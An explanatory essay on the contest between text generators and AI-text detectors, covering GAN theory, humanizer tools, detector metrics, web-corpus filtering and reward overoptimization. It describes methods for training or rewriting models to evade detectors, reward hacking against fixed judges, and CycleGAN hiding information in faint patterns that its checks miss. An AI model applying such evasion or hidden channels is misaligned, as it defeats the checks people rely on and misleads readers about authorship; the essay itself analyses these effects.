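# The contest between generators and detectors, and what it does to training data

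## Generators, discriminators and detectors: the basic ideas

A generator is a model that produces samples, such as text or images. A detector is a classifier or statistical test used to judge whether an existing sample came from a machine. Schools and publishers now use detectors to screen submitted writing, and others sell tools that help machine text evade detection. The contest also affects people who take no part in it, because much of the text ends up on the public web, the largest source of text for training new language models.

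A hypothetical firm sells articles to websites. It asks a chatbot for a piece on home insurance and offers it to an editor, whose detector gives it a 97% chance of being machine-made. The firm runs the article through a rewriting tool, checks the score, and repeats until the score drops to 12%. The rewriting also changes a date in the article. The editor publishes it under a person's name. A few weeks later a web archive copies the page, and a laboratory collecting training text downloads the archive.

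The rewriting step is an ordinary commercial service. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) cites one vendor, Undetectable AI, that refunds the cost if a detector still flags its output. AI-written text has also been published under a false human name. In 2025 the magazine Wired retracted a feature on online weddings by a freelance writer calling herself Margaux Blanchard. Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* reports that the editors grew suspicious only when the writer could not supply ordinary payment details. One of them then ran the story through two detection tools, and both rated it likely human. Several people quoted in the story did not appear to exist. Whether anyone had reworked it to pass a detector is unknown, so the tools' failure was not necessarily the result of evasion.

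A humanizer, as the trade calls it, is software that rewrites machine text so that detectors classify it as human. Evasive text is the broader term for any machine text intended to get that classification, whether someone trained a model to produce it, selected it from many attempts, or rewrote it.

### Three kinds of contest

The word "adversarial" covers three quite different arrangements, and results from one often do not carry over to the others.

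In joint training, the generator and discriminator learn together. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) paired a generator, which turned random noise into samples such as images of digits, with a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell those samples from real data. The paper compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. Each round of training updates the discriminator and then the generator, so what fools the discriminator in one round may fail in the next. The discriminator's purpose is to improve the generator, and it has served that purpose when it can no longer tell generated samples from real ones. Goodfellow and colleagues also warned that if the generator trains for too long without an update to the discriminator, it may turn many different inputs into the same output, making its samples less diverse.

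Training against a fixed detector removes that update. Someone adjusts a generator, or a single text, until the detector gives the desired score. If the detector mistakes some pattern for a mark of human writing, people can exploit that mistake for as long as the detector is in use. Some researchers have done this with reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model towards whatever earns it a reward, using the detector's score as the reward. The firm with the insurance article used a cruder version of the same approach.

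The remaining arrangement is mutual adaptation, in which many people and firms respond to one another over years. Nobody runs it and it has no single objective. For example, volunteer editors at Wikipedia compiled a list of habits that give chatbot prose away. In January 2026, the entrepreneur Siqi Chen released a plugin that tells a chatbot to avoid 24 of those habits (Edwards, 2026, *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells*, Ars Technica). Detectors also give writers who use AI a reason to hide it better. Ruberry (2026), in *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram*, wrote that people credit the commercial detector Pangram with exposing AI use at The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal and with helping to sink a lucrative book deal.

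Human writers also adapt to detectors. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience. Several detectors flagged a writing sample she had produced without AI. She now avoids certain words and sentence patterns, has stopped using em dashes, and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping the inconsistency will look human. As a result, some of the human writing that detector developers collect in 2026 has already been shaped by detectors.

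When a generator and a discriminator are trained together under ideal conditions, the generator provably ends up reproducing the distribution of the real data exactly. This guarantee doesn't apply to a humanizer, which works against a fixed detector, or to the open web, where developers update generators and detectors at different times and for different reasons.

A detector can also begin as a discriminator in joint training. RADAR, for example, was trained against a model that paraphrases text, then released as a detector for use on other people's writing.

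### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Suppose that after "The committee voted to" a model gives "approve" a probability of 50%, "reject" 30%, "delay" 15% and "adjourn" 5%. Two common settings change how the software picks the next word. Temperature makes the probabilities more or less even. At 1.0 they stay as they are, while at 0.5 the software squares each one and rescales, which raises "approve" to about 68% and lowers "adjourn" to below 1%. Top-p discards the least likely words. At 0.9 the software keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to at least 90%. Here it keeps the first three, so "adjourn" can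 never appear. Lowering either setting tends to make text more coherent, but it also reduces the rare choices that, over millions of documents, account for much of a language's variety.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so more predictable text has lower perplexity. If a model gave every token in a passage a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4, as though there were four equally likely options at each step. Machine text often has low perplexity because a sampler mostly draws likely tokens, and several detectors rely on this. This also leads them to misclassify some predictable human writing. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that text from a language model's own training data also tends to be unusually predictable for that model. That could explain why one detector gave 98.7% confidence that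 a passage from Janelle Shane's 2019 book about AI was machine-generated.

How human a text looks to a detector depends a good deal on which model wrote it. Developers first train a base model, which learns only to continue documents like those on the web. They then train it further on examples of requests and good answers, and usually on people's preferences between answers, to produce an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind a chatbot. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, gave both versions of the same models an opening sentence to continue, and had two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, score only the continuation. When a person had written the opening sentence, GPTZero rated the continuations from the base version of Llama-3-8B 96.7% likely to be human on average, and Pangram rated them 98.8% likely. The averages for the instruction-tuned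 version were 30.3% and 17.1%.

Nobody had tuned the base model to evade detectors. Xu and colleagues conclude that current detectors respond more to the traces of instruction tuning, and to the immediate context, than to any fixed property of machine text. If so, an "AI detector" largely detects chatbot style, and entirely machine-made text can pass if it lacks that style.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

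Perplexity-based detectors such as Binoculars need no labelled examples, whereas trained classifiers such as Pangram learn from large collections of human and machine text. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) tested another kind of detector. They used Jev, a general-purpose model that returns a probability for each answer it is offered, and asked it only who produced the text.

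However a detector is built, it outputs a score, with higher scores meaning the text is more machine-like. Someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged as machine-written. Six invented texts show how this works.

| Text | Written by | Score | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Person | 0.10 | Human |
| B | Person | 0.30 | Human |
| C | Person | 0.60 | Machine (false positive) |
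| D | Model | 0.40 | Human (false negative) |
| E | Model | 0.55 | Machine |
| F | Model | 0.90 | Machine |

The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector wrongly calls machine-made, here one in three. At this threshold the detector catches two of the three machine texts. If the threshold is raised to 0.7, the detector no longer flags text C, but it catches only F.

AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text, so it doesn't depend on any threshold. The three machine texts (D, E and F) and three human texts (A, B and C) form nine pairs. D and E each score higher than A and B but not C, and F scores higher than all three. The detector therefore ranks seven of the nine pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. If a humanizer rewrites F until its score falls to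 0.25, F outranks only A. The detector then ranks only five pairs correctly, and its AUROC drops to 0.56, close to guessing. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank human texts as more machine-like than machine texts. Wang and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39 for two perplexity-based detectors on passages that 2026 models had rewritten in a deliberately stereotyped AI style.

A detector with a good AUROC can still make many errors at a given threshold. If every score in the table were half as large, the ranking and the AUROC would be unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5 would catch nothing. Wang and colleagues found the opposite problem with Jev, which separated human originals from humanized rewrites with an AUROC of 0.864 but called 24% of the originals AI at a threshold of 0.5. When they moved the threshold so that it flagged only 5% of the human texts, Jev caught 57%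 of the rewrites. They set that threshold on the test texts themselves, which a school or publisher would not be able to do.

The false-positive rate also doesn't reflect how much of the text is machine-written. If 20 of 1,000 submissions are machine-written, a detector that catches all 20 with a false-positive rate of 5% will also flag 49 of the 980 written by people, so most of the submissions it flags are human-written even though its error rate sounds small.

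### From web page to training corpus

Most open collections of training text begin with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes how seven of the largest were built. Builders extract the text from each page, apply simple rules on language, length and leftover computer code, and remove identical and nearly identical pages. The last step is often to run a classifier trained to tell high-quality text from average text. A filter is a rule or classifier that decides which documents enter a dataset.

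The order of filtering and duplicate removal varies, and the amount of text is very large. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes turning 96 Common Crawl snapshots into 15 trillion tokens, with some filters applied before duplicates were removed and others after. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, describes how filtering and removing duplicates reduced 252.6 billion documents, drawn from 104 crawls, to 9.7 billion. At that scale, nobody reads more than a tiny sample, and whatever the filters do not measure goes through unexamined.

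Machine text now makes up a large part of the raw material for training data. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and estimated that about 24% of crawlable pages held AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, against almost none before 2022. Pages archived before 2022 contain very little chatbot text, so a detector's flags on those pages are mostly false positives. Visokay and colleagues used these pages, along with benchmarks of known origin, to correct the later figures. The correction works for an average over many pages, but it doesn't identify the particular pages a model wrote, which a dataset builder would need to know to exclude machine text.

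### What "quality" means

Whether evasive text degrades data depends on what one wants from data, and "quality" has at least three senses here.

Accuracy means that the statements in a document are true. A verifier checks this, regardless of who or what wrote the document. Variety is the range of facts, styles and opinions across a whole collection, so one document is not enough to measure it. A thousand accurate articles that all follow the same outline have little variety. Correct labels of origin mean that documents presented as human writing were written by humans. These labels matter most in a reference corpus, a collection that researchers treat as known human writing and use to train or test detectors.

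The three don't always go together. A correct weather summary written by a model but published under a reporter's name is accurate but mislabelled. A person's sincere account of a false rumour is inaccurate, though its authorship is labelled correctly. The Wired feature was both inaccurate and mislabelled. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing advises editors not to treat the signs themselves as the problem to fix, because removing only the signs could make detection harder and leave the deeper faults in place.

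Dataset builders often use "quality" in yet another sense. *CORTEX* (2026), which compares several pipelines for web text, lists factual accuracy and expression quality as separate criteria. A fluent article with a wrong date can score well on expression, and a filter that rewards good prose would not reject it for the error.

### The chain of claims

The proposition that fooling detectors degrades training data joins several smaller claims, and each could fail separately:

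1. A generator that someone trains or edits against a detector learns to pass that detector, which is a different skill from being accurate, varied or human.
2. The changes that make a text pass also damage its content.
3. Developers who retrain their detectors on evasive text do not catch up with it for long.
4. As machine text comes to resemble human writing more closely, detection runs into limits that no better detector could remove.
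5. Evasive text gets through the filters that dataset builders use, in amounts large enough to matter.
6. Once inside, it counts as human writing, including in reference corpora.
7. Models that learn from the resulting data become less accurate and less varied, in the way that researchers call model collapse when training on model output goes on over several generations.

Breaking different links in the chain would have different effects. If rewriting left facts intact, false labels of origin could still spoil a reference corpus. But if filters removed evasive text for an unrelated reason, such as clumsy style, the damage to its content would not reach a later model.

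## How a generator and a discriminator train each other

The joint training that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 goes by the name generative adversarial network, or GAN. In the formulas below, G is the generator and D the discriminator, and D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sample x came from the real data. One number, the value function, governs the training of both:

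V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real samples + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated samples

Logarithms here are natural. A discriminator that gave 1 to every real sample and 0 to every generated one would bring V to 0, its highest possible value. One that answered 0.5 every time would score 2 × log 0.5, or −1.386. Training moves the discriminator's parameters to raise V and the generator's parameters to lower it, in alternation:

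1. Generate a batch of samples and draw a batch of real ones.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly in the direction that raises V. Repeat this k times (Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, the cheapest choice).
3. Generate a new batch, hold the discriminator still, and adjust the generator slightly in the direction that lowers V.
4. Start again.

The direction of each adjustment comes from a gradient, which measures how V would change with a small change in each parameter. For the generator, the calculation works backwards through the discriminator. It finds how each pixel of a generated image would have to change to raise D(x), and then how the generator's parameters would have to change to shift the pixels that way.

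This form of the game is attractive mainly because it is easy to analyse, according to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to the method. It works less well at the start of training, when generated samples are poor and the discriminator rejects them with confidence. If D(x) is 0.01, log(1 − D(x)) barely moves when the discriminator's underlying score changes, so the generator gets almost no guidance. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to raise log D(x) instead. This keeps the same end point, and at D(x) = 0.01 the gradient with respect to that score is 99 times as strong.

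### The best discriminator and the equilibrium

Suppose the generator stays fixed, and take a single outcome x that has probability p_data(x) in the real data and p_g(x) in the generator's output. Its contribution to V is

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives the best possible discriminator:

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

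If x is equally common in the real data and the generator's output, the discriminator's best output is 0.5. If x is three times as common in the generator's output as in the real data, the best output is 0.25.

The next step is to put D* back into V. Write m for the even mixture of the two distributions, (p_data + p_g)/2. Each denominator is then 2m, and taking the factor of 2 out of both logarithms leaves

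V = −log 4 + KL(p_data ‖ m) + KL(p_g ‖ m)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from the first of two distributions, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two give to that outcome. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is half the sum of the two KL terms, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to log 2, about 0.693, for distributions with no outcomes in common. So against the best discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. V reaches its minimum, about −1.386, only when the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, and D*(x) is then 0.5 everywhere.

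Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this equilibrium if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and the updates change the generator's distribution directly. The proof doesn't cover real training, which changes the parameters of a network of limited size.

### A coin-flip example

Let the real data be flips of a fair coin, and let the generator start out producing heads 90% of the time. The best discriminator gives heads 0.5/1.4 = 0.357 and tails 0.5/0.6 = 0.833. The value is

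0.5 log 0.357 + 0.5 log 0.833 + 0.9 log 0.643 + 0.1 log 0.167 = −1.183

This is 0.203 above the equilibrium value, so the divergence is half that, or 0.102 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The table adds three other positions the generator might take, each with the best discriminator for that position.

| Generator's heads / tails | D* for heads | D* for tails | V | Divergence (nats) |
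|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.357 | 0.833 | −1.183 | 0.102 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.385 | 0.714 | −1.285 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −1.386 | 0 |
| 0 / 1 | 1.000 | 0.333 | −0.955 | 0.216 |

In the top row, tails score higher than heads, so the generator should produce more tails. A small step to 80% heads halves the divergence. But if the discriminator isn't updated after that step, tails still score 0.833 and heads 0.357, and the generator does best by producing only tails. That puts it in the bottom row, where the divergence is twice what it was at the start. Once the discriminator adjusts to the new output, heads score 1 and the generator swings back toward heads.

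The bottom row is a small example of mode collapse, in which a generator produces only some of the kinds of sample in the data. The original algorithm addresses this by keeping the discriminator close to its optimum while the generator changes slowly.

### What the discriminator misses

The generator never receives a real example. It learns about the data only from gradients that pass through the discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as a possible advantage, since pieces of the training data can't be copied directly into the generator's parameters. It also means that the generator doesn't learn to correct differences between its output and real data that the discriminator fails to detect.

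Suppose the samples are short news items, and the generator matches real items in length but gets half of its dates wrong. If the discriminator responds only to length, its best output is 0.5 for every item. V is then −1.386, the same as at equilibrium, and the generator gets no training signal to correct its dates. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) states more generally that when the discriminator is not optimal, training minimises only a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This bound can be zero while the true divergence is large.

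*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) showed that a discriminator of realistic size can fail to detect a generator that only returns random picks from a fixed list of real samples. If the list contains at least a constant times p log(p/ε)/ε² samples, then almost certainly no discriminator with p parameters can separate this generator from the full data distribution by more than ε. (The exact condition also includes terms for how sharply the networks respond to their parameters.) Yet such a generator can be as bad as possible by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure in the 2014 proof. For a bell-shaped distribution, Arora and colleagues calculated that the divergence from any finite list of samples is log 2, the maximum.

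More training data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's capacity. The theorem has an unspecified constant, so it gives no figure for a particular network. It shows only that a generator whose output has little variety could fool the discriminator, not that training will produce one. Arora and colleagues report that follow-up experiments did find the problem in practice. They also note that if human vision works like a network of moderate capacity, generated images could look realistic to people even though the generator had not learned the true distribution.

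Enlarging the discriminator can also hurt generalization. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) found that the set of possible discriminators has to be rich enough to tell distributions apart, yet small enough that success on the training samples carries over to new ones. Arora and colleagues trained a mixture of five generators against five discriminators. On a standard set of small images, this raised the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, from 7.16 to 7.72. A single pair of about the same total size reached 7.34, and real images score 11.24.

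When the networks are limited in size, the game between generator and discriminator may have no stable end point, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every fixed choice loses to another. Arora and colleagues proved that an approximate equilibrium exists if the generator is large enough, but they left open whether ordinary training would find it.

### Information hidden in generated maps

Adding another check to the training doesn't necessarily close such gaps. CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One generator turned photographs into maps and another turned maps into photographs, with a discriminator for each kind of image. An extra term in the loss penalised any difference between a photograph and its reconstruction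 after translation to a map and back. This term was meant to make the map represent what was in the photograph.

The reconstructed photographs matched the originals almost perfectly, including details that the map didn't show. In one case, a white roof had a pattern of black dots that reappeared in the reconstruction, even though the map showed plain grey in that spot. When Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast of the generated maps, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in regions that had looked blank.

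Further tests showed that this pattern held most of the information about the photograph. Noise of only three brightness levels out of 256, too faint for a person to notice, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as far stronger noise. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across larger patches had little effect, even though it altered the part of the map that people read.

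A map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, so many different photographs fit the same map. An ordinary map therefore can't pass the return-trip check, and training favoured any channel that carried the missing detail. The discriminator for maps should have discouraged this, because the pattern distinguished generated maps from real ones, but it evidently wasn't sensitive enough to eliminate the pattern. The generator that rebuilt the photographs also grew more responsive to tiny patterns during training, which made the channel easier to use. Chu and colleagues saw the same behaviour on other image collections. The system met both requirements, since it produced realistic maps and recovered the photographs, but the visible maps became no more informative.

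### Why text was harder

The discriminator's gradient can reach an image generator because pixel brightness can change by tiny amounts. A text generator picks whole words, and once it has picked "approve", no version of that word is 1% closer to "reject". The gradient therefore can't pass back through the sampling step to the generator.

SeqGAN, a text system from 2017, got around this with reinforcement learning, as *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) explains. The discriminator scored a finished sentence, and the update made the word choices in high-scoring sentences more likely. A single score for a whole sentence gives little information about which word lowered it. SeqGAN therefore completed each partial sentence several times at random and used the scores of the completed sentences, which gave earlier feedback but required more computation.

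Researchers tried adversarial training on language models because ordinary training has a mismatch known as exposure bias. A language model normally learns by maximum likelihood, predicting each word of a real text from the real words before it. When it generates text, it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. Many suspected that this made long passages incoherent. Adversarial training avoids the mismatch by scoring the model on its own output.

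Several of the resulting systems reported better sentences, but most of the papers measured only quality. Caccia and colleagues compared these systems with an ordinary model at a lower temperature. In one test the training text came from a known artificial source, so they could measure quality by how probable each generated sentence was under that source, with lower scores meaning more probable sentences. SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the best adversarial system 6.91. The ordinary model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1.0, 5.50 at 0.4, and 4.58 at 0.001. Because the test measured only quality, the model scored best at 0.001, where it had collapsed completely and repeated a single sentence.

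A fair comparison has to hold variety equal, so Caccia and colleagues ran their models across a range of temperatures. The ordinary models did better than almost every adversarial one throughout the range, and the one adversarial-style method that kept pace on artificial text fell behind on real news. On news, LeakGAN, one of the stronger adversarial systems, scored 0.27 for overlap with real articles in sequences of up to five words, and 0.51 for overlap among its own sentences, a sign of repetition. The ordinary model at a temperature of 0.8 scored better on both, with 0.32 and 0.41.

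The spread of the generator's word probabilities dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. The best adversarial models were the ones that adversarial training had changed least, with a long period of ordinary training beforehand and the smallest updates. All of these networks were small by current standards. *InitialGAN* (2022) later reported the first adversarial text model to beat maximum likelihood without pretraining, but the model trained too slowly for large datasets.

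### Language models with co-trained critics

By 2025, generators were already fluent before adversarial training started, reinforcement learning had become routine, and a large language model could do the discriminator's job. Papers call this model a critic or a judge.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used the method to train smaller models on answers from GPT-5-Chat. Their discriminator learned to score the larger model's answer above the smaller one's, and the smaller model was trained to raise its score. A 14-billion-parameter model went from 50.0 to 52.1 on held-out chat prompts graded by GPT-4o. Direct imitation of the same answers brought it to 50.6, and GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. In a toy version of the experiment, the adversarially trained model concentrated on the part of the larger model's range that it could reproduce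 well, while the model trained by imitation tried to cover the whole range. Chi and colleagues consider this concentration helpful, but it would be a drawback for someone who wanted varied text.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) examines how this training can become unstable when the discriminator trains only on the student's latest answers. If the student temporarily switches from making up facts to refusing questions, the discriminator gets few examples from which to learn to penalise made-up facts, and they can return. Filling half of each training batch with older comparisons raised the students' results by 1 to 2 percentage points. With these comparisons, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once during training, compared with six times without them.

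Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, found that a memory of this kind mattered even more for mathematics. They trained a single model both to answer questions and to pick the expert's answer out of a pair. On a set of mathematics problems, their smallest model reached 41.3% accuracy with the memory of past answers and 35.4% without it, about the same as direct imitation (35.7%). Their largest model reached 57.5%. The best alternative without an answer checker reached 49.3%, and training with a checker reached 66.2%.

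Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) report the strongest results in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. Their judge estimated the probability that an answer came from a set of reference answers, and that probability was the generator's only reward. On three tasks they could also check the answers exactly, but they did not use these checks to train the generator. Judge sizes in the table are in billions of parameters (B).

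| Task | Smaller judge | Larger judge | Exact checker as reward | Direct imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 86.1% (0.6B) | 94.9% (4B) | 93.8% | 0.5% |
| Reaching a target number with given integers, in code | 71.8% (1.7B) | 87.8% (32B) | 85.8% | 44.9% |
| Deriving a chemical formula from a molecule's structure | 77.3% (8B) | 81.6% (32B) | 67.9% | 94.5% |

The adversarial runs lasted longer than the runs with an exact checker, and on the chemistry task plain imitation beat everything else. Even so, these generators became accurate by learning to pass a discriminator, which suggests that accuracy and passing a discriminator are not always separate skills. The tasks favoured this result, because an answer that is a single number has no style to copy. Once the format is right, a generator can get closer to the reference answers only by being correct. A capable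 judge can also detect signs of correctness from the question and answer it is given. The smaller judges left more errors uncorrected, which is consistent with the work on limited capacity.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result when they trained a model to fix faulty programs. When the only reward came from a discriminator that compared its fixes with human ones, the model learned to make small edits like a human programmer's, but its accuracy did not improve. With only unit tests as the reward, it fixed more programs but tended to rewrite them from scratch. Multiplying the two rewards raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small. Their discriminator started as a copy of the generator. Bou and colleagues used judges of up to 32 billion parameters on these tasks and trained for longer, which may explain part of the difference.

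Style is easier for a discriminator to pick up. When Damani and colleagues gave theirs full stories by people and by the model, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. Giving it short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the same problem by changing the labels. They labelled the model's own solutions good when the answers matched the expert's, and labelled expert solutions bad after inserting errors into them, so the discriminator could no longer infer a solution's label from who wrote it.

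Co-training can also preserve variety. Bou and colleagues asked a model for research abstracts without naming a field, and used only biomedical abstracts as references. Nearly all of the output became biomedical, but its diversity dipped and then returned to about the starting level. With a judge that was never updated, the same model ended up writing almost exclusively about microplastics in oysters.

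In the last experiment, the model wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from the title alone. Evaluators who held or were pursuing a biomedical PhD saw a real abstract beside a generated one and had to pick the generated one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time, up from 44% before the adversarial training. For three leading commercial models, they chose wrongly only 21% to 37% of the time. As training went on, the abstracts increasingly built their hypotheses on preliminary findings. The model had no real findings, so it made them up, and the judge had no information to check them against.

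## What a model learns when a detector's score is its reward

The research abstracts that drifted towards microplastics in oysters came from a model whose judge never changed during training. People who train a model to evade a commercial detector usually train against a fixed judge too, because the detector's developer doesn't retrain it between rounds.

A fixed detector's errors stay the same throughout training, so if it rates scrambled sentences as human, the model can keep moving towards them. Similarly, a coin-flipping generator that keeps adjusting to an outdated discriminator can overshoot even odds and produce only tails.

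### Reward minus a penalty

Most researchers who train against a detector reward the model for a human-looking score and charge it for moving away from where it started. Let π_ref be the starting model's distribution over texts, π the distribution of the model in training, and r(y) the reward for a text y, such as the detector's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it. Training looks for the π that maximises

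average of r(y) over texts from π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by β. It is zero while the model's probabilities match those it started with, and it grows as they shift. If β were zero, the best strategy would be to produce only the highest-scoring text, however strange.

For any β above zero, the solution has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Cai and colleagues include a short proof. Because the KL divergence is itself an average over texts from π, both terms of the objective fit under one average, and rearranging them gives

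β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Nothing the model does can change the first term. The second is at best zero, which it reaches only when π equals π*.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In this view, the detector's score only reweights texts that the starting model could already produce. If a true sentence and a false one get the same score, their relative probabilities do not change. Training can change the model's accuracy only to the extent that accuracy correlates with the score.

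Suppose a model produces three types of output. Plain text makes up 90% and gets a human score of 0.2. Unusual but sound text makes up 9% and scores 0.6. The remaining 1% is garbled, and the detector mistakenly scores it 0.95. At β = 0.1, the weights before dividing by Z are 0.90 × e² = 6.65 for plain text, 0.09 × e⁶ = 36.3 for unusual text and 0.01 × e⁹·⁵ = 133.6 for garbled text. Garbled text therefore makes up 133.6/176.6, or about 76%, of the optimal mix. The table gives the optimal mix for this and two higher values of β, with rounded shares.

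| β | Plain | Unusual but sound | Garbled | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 85% | 13% | 2% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 33% | 21% | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 21% | 76% | 0.85 |

The odds of garbled text against plain text grow by a factor of exp(0.75/β), which is about 2 at β = 1 and about 1,800 at β = 0.1, so cutting the penalty for moving tenfold has far more than a tenfold effect. The average score rises in every row, so someone watching only the score would see steady improvement. The share of unusual but sound text rises at first and then falls.

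### Goodhart's law

This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who put forward the idea in a 1975 article on British monetary policy. People usually quote it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The true objective is normally human approval, which is expensive to measure repeatedly, so they used a large reward model, a network that scores answers, in place of human judges. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one and optimised language models against the imitations. The large model's score first rose and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising.

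The curves were regular enough to predict. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. When Gao and colleagues generated n answers and kept the one the imitation scored highest, the true score followed d(a − bd), where a and b depend on the imitation. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. They chose the formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and it still held when they raised n to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(a − b log d). Imitations that were larger or trained on more data allowed more optimisation before the true score fell.

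In these experiments, the true score at any given distance from the starting model was the same with a KL penalty as without it, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds for detectors too, the penalty limits how far a model goes wrong but doesn't steer it towards better text.

For the true score to fall, the imitation must badly overrate some outputs that optimisation can reach, like the garbled 1% above. Random error isn't enough, because if the imitation's score were the true score plus bell-shaped noise, raising it would still raise the true score, though by less (half as much if the noise varied as widely as the true score).

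*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, with no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the part of the curve where the true reward falls as the measured reward rises, which it calls an extreme form of Goodhart's law.

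A reward model is trained to predict what people like, while a detector estimates whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Everything the trained model writes is machine-made, so a rising detector score never means that its text has become more human in origin, even early in training. The text may still improve if the detector gives higher scores to qualities that readers also like, but the objective doesn't require that.

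### Llama-2 against a detector

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*. They had the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama-2 write two continuations of the opening words of each web article. A detector scored both, and the one it rated more human became the preferred text of the pair. The model then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. DPO aims at the same penalised objective as above. Using the detector's scores directly as rewards worked much worse in their tests.

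For each detector, they trained three models, with β at 5, 0.5 and 0.05, and reported the most evasive one whose perplexity on human-written web text had risen by no more than 1. For RoBERTa-large, a classifier released by OpenAI, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.63 while perplexity rose from 8.7 to 9.0. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts human writing, so it is only indirect evidence about the quality of the model's own writing.

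In a more direct test of quality, GPT-4 compared passages from each trained model with passages from the original model and picked the more fluent and coherent of each pair. The training and test passages in this test covered the same range of topics.

| β | AUROC of RoBERTa-large | Perplexity on human text | Comparisons won against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.84 | 8.7 | 50.0% |
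| 5 | 0.71 | 8.9 | 54.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 9.0 | 52.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 11.7 | 41.1% |

As the worked example would suggest, small gains in evasion came with no visible loss of quality, while the largest gain came with worse text. The values of β don't carry over from the example, though. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Humanizing the Machine*, point out that ranking pairs by a detector works approximately like using the detector's score multiplied by a large constant. A β of 5 in this experiment can therefore push a model much further than a β of 1 does in the example.

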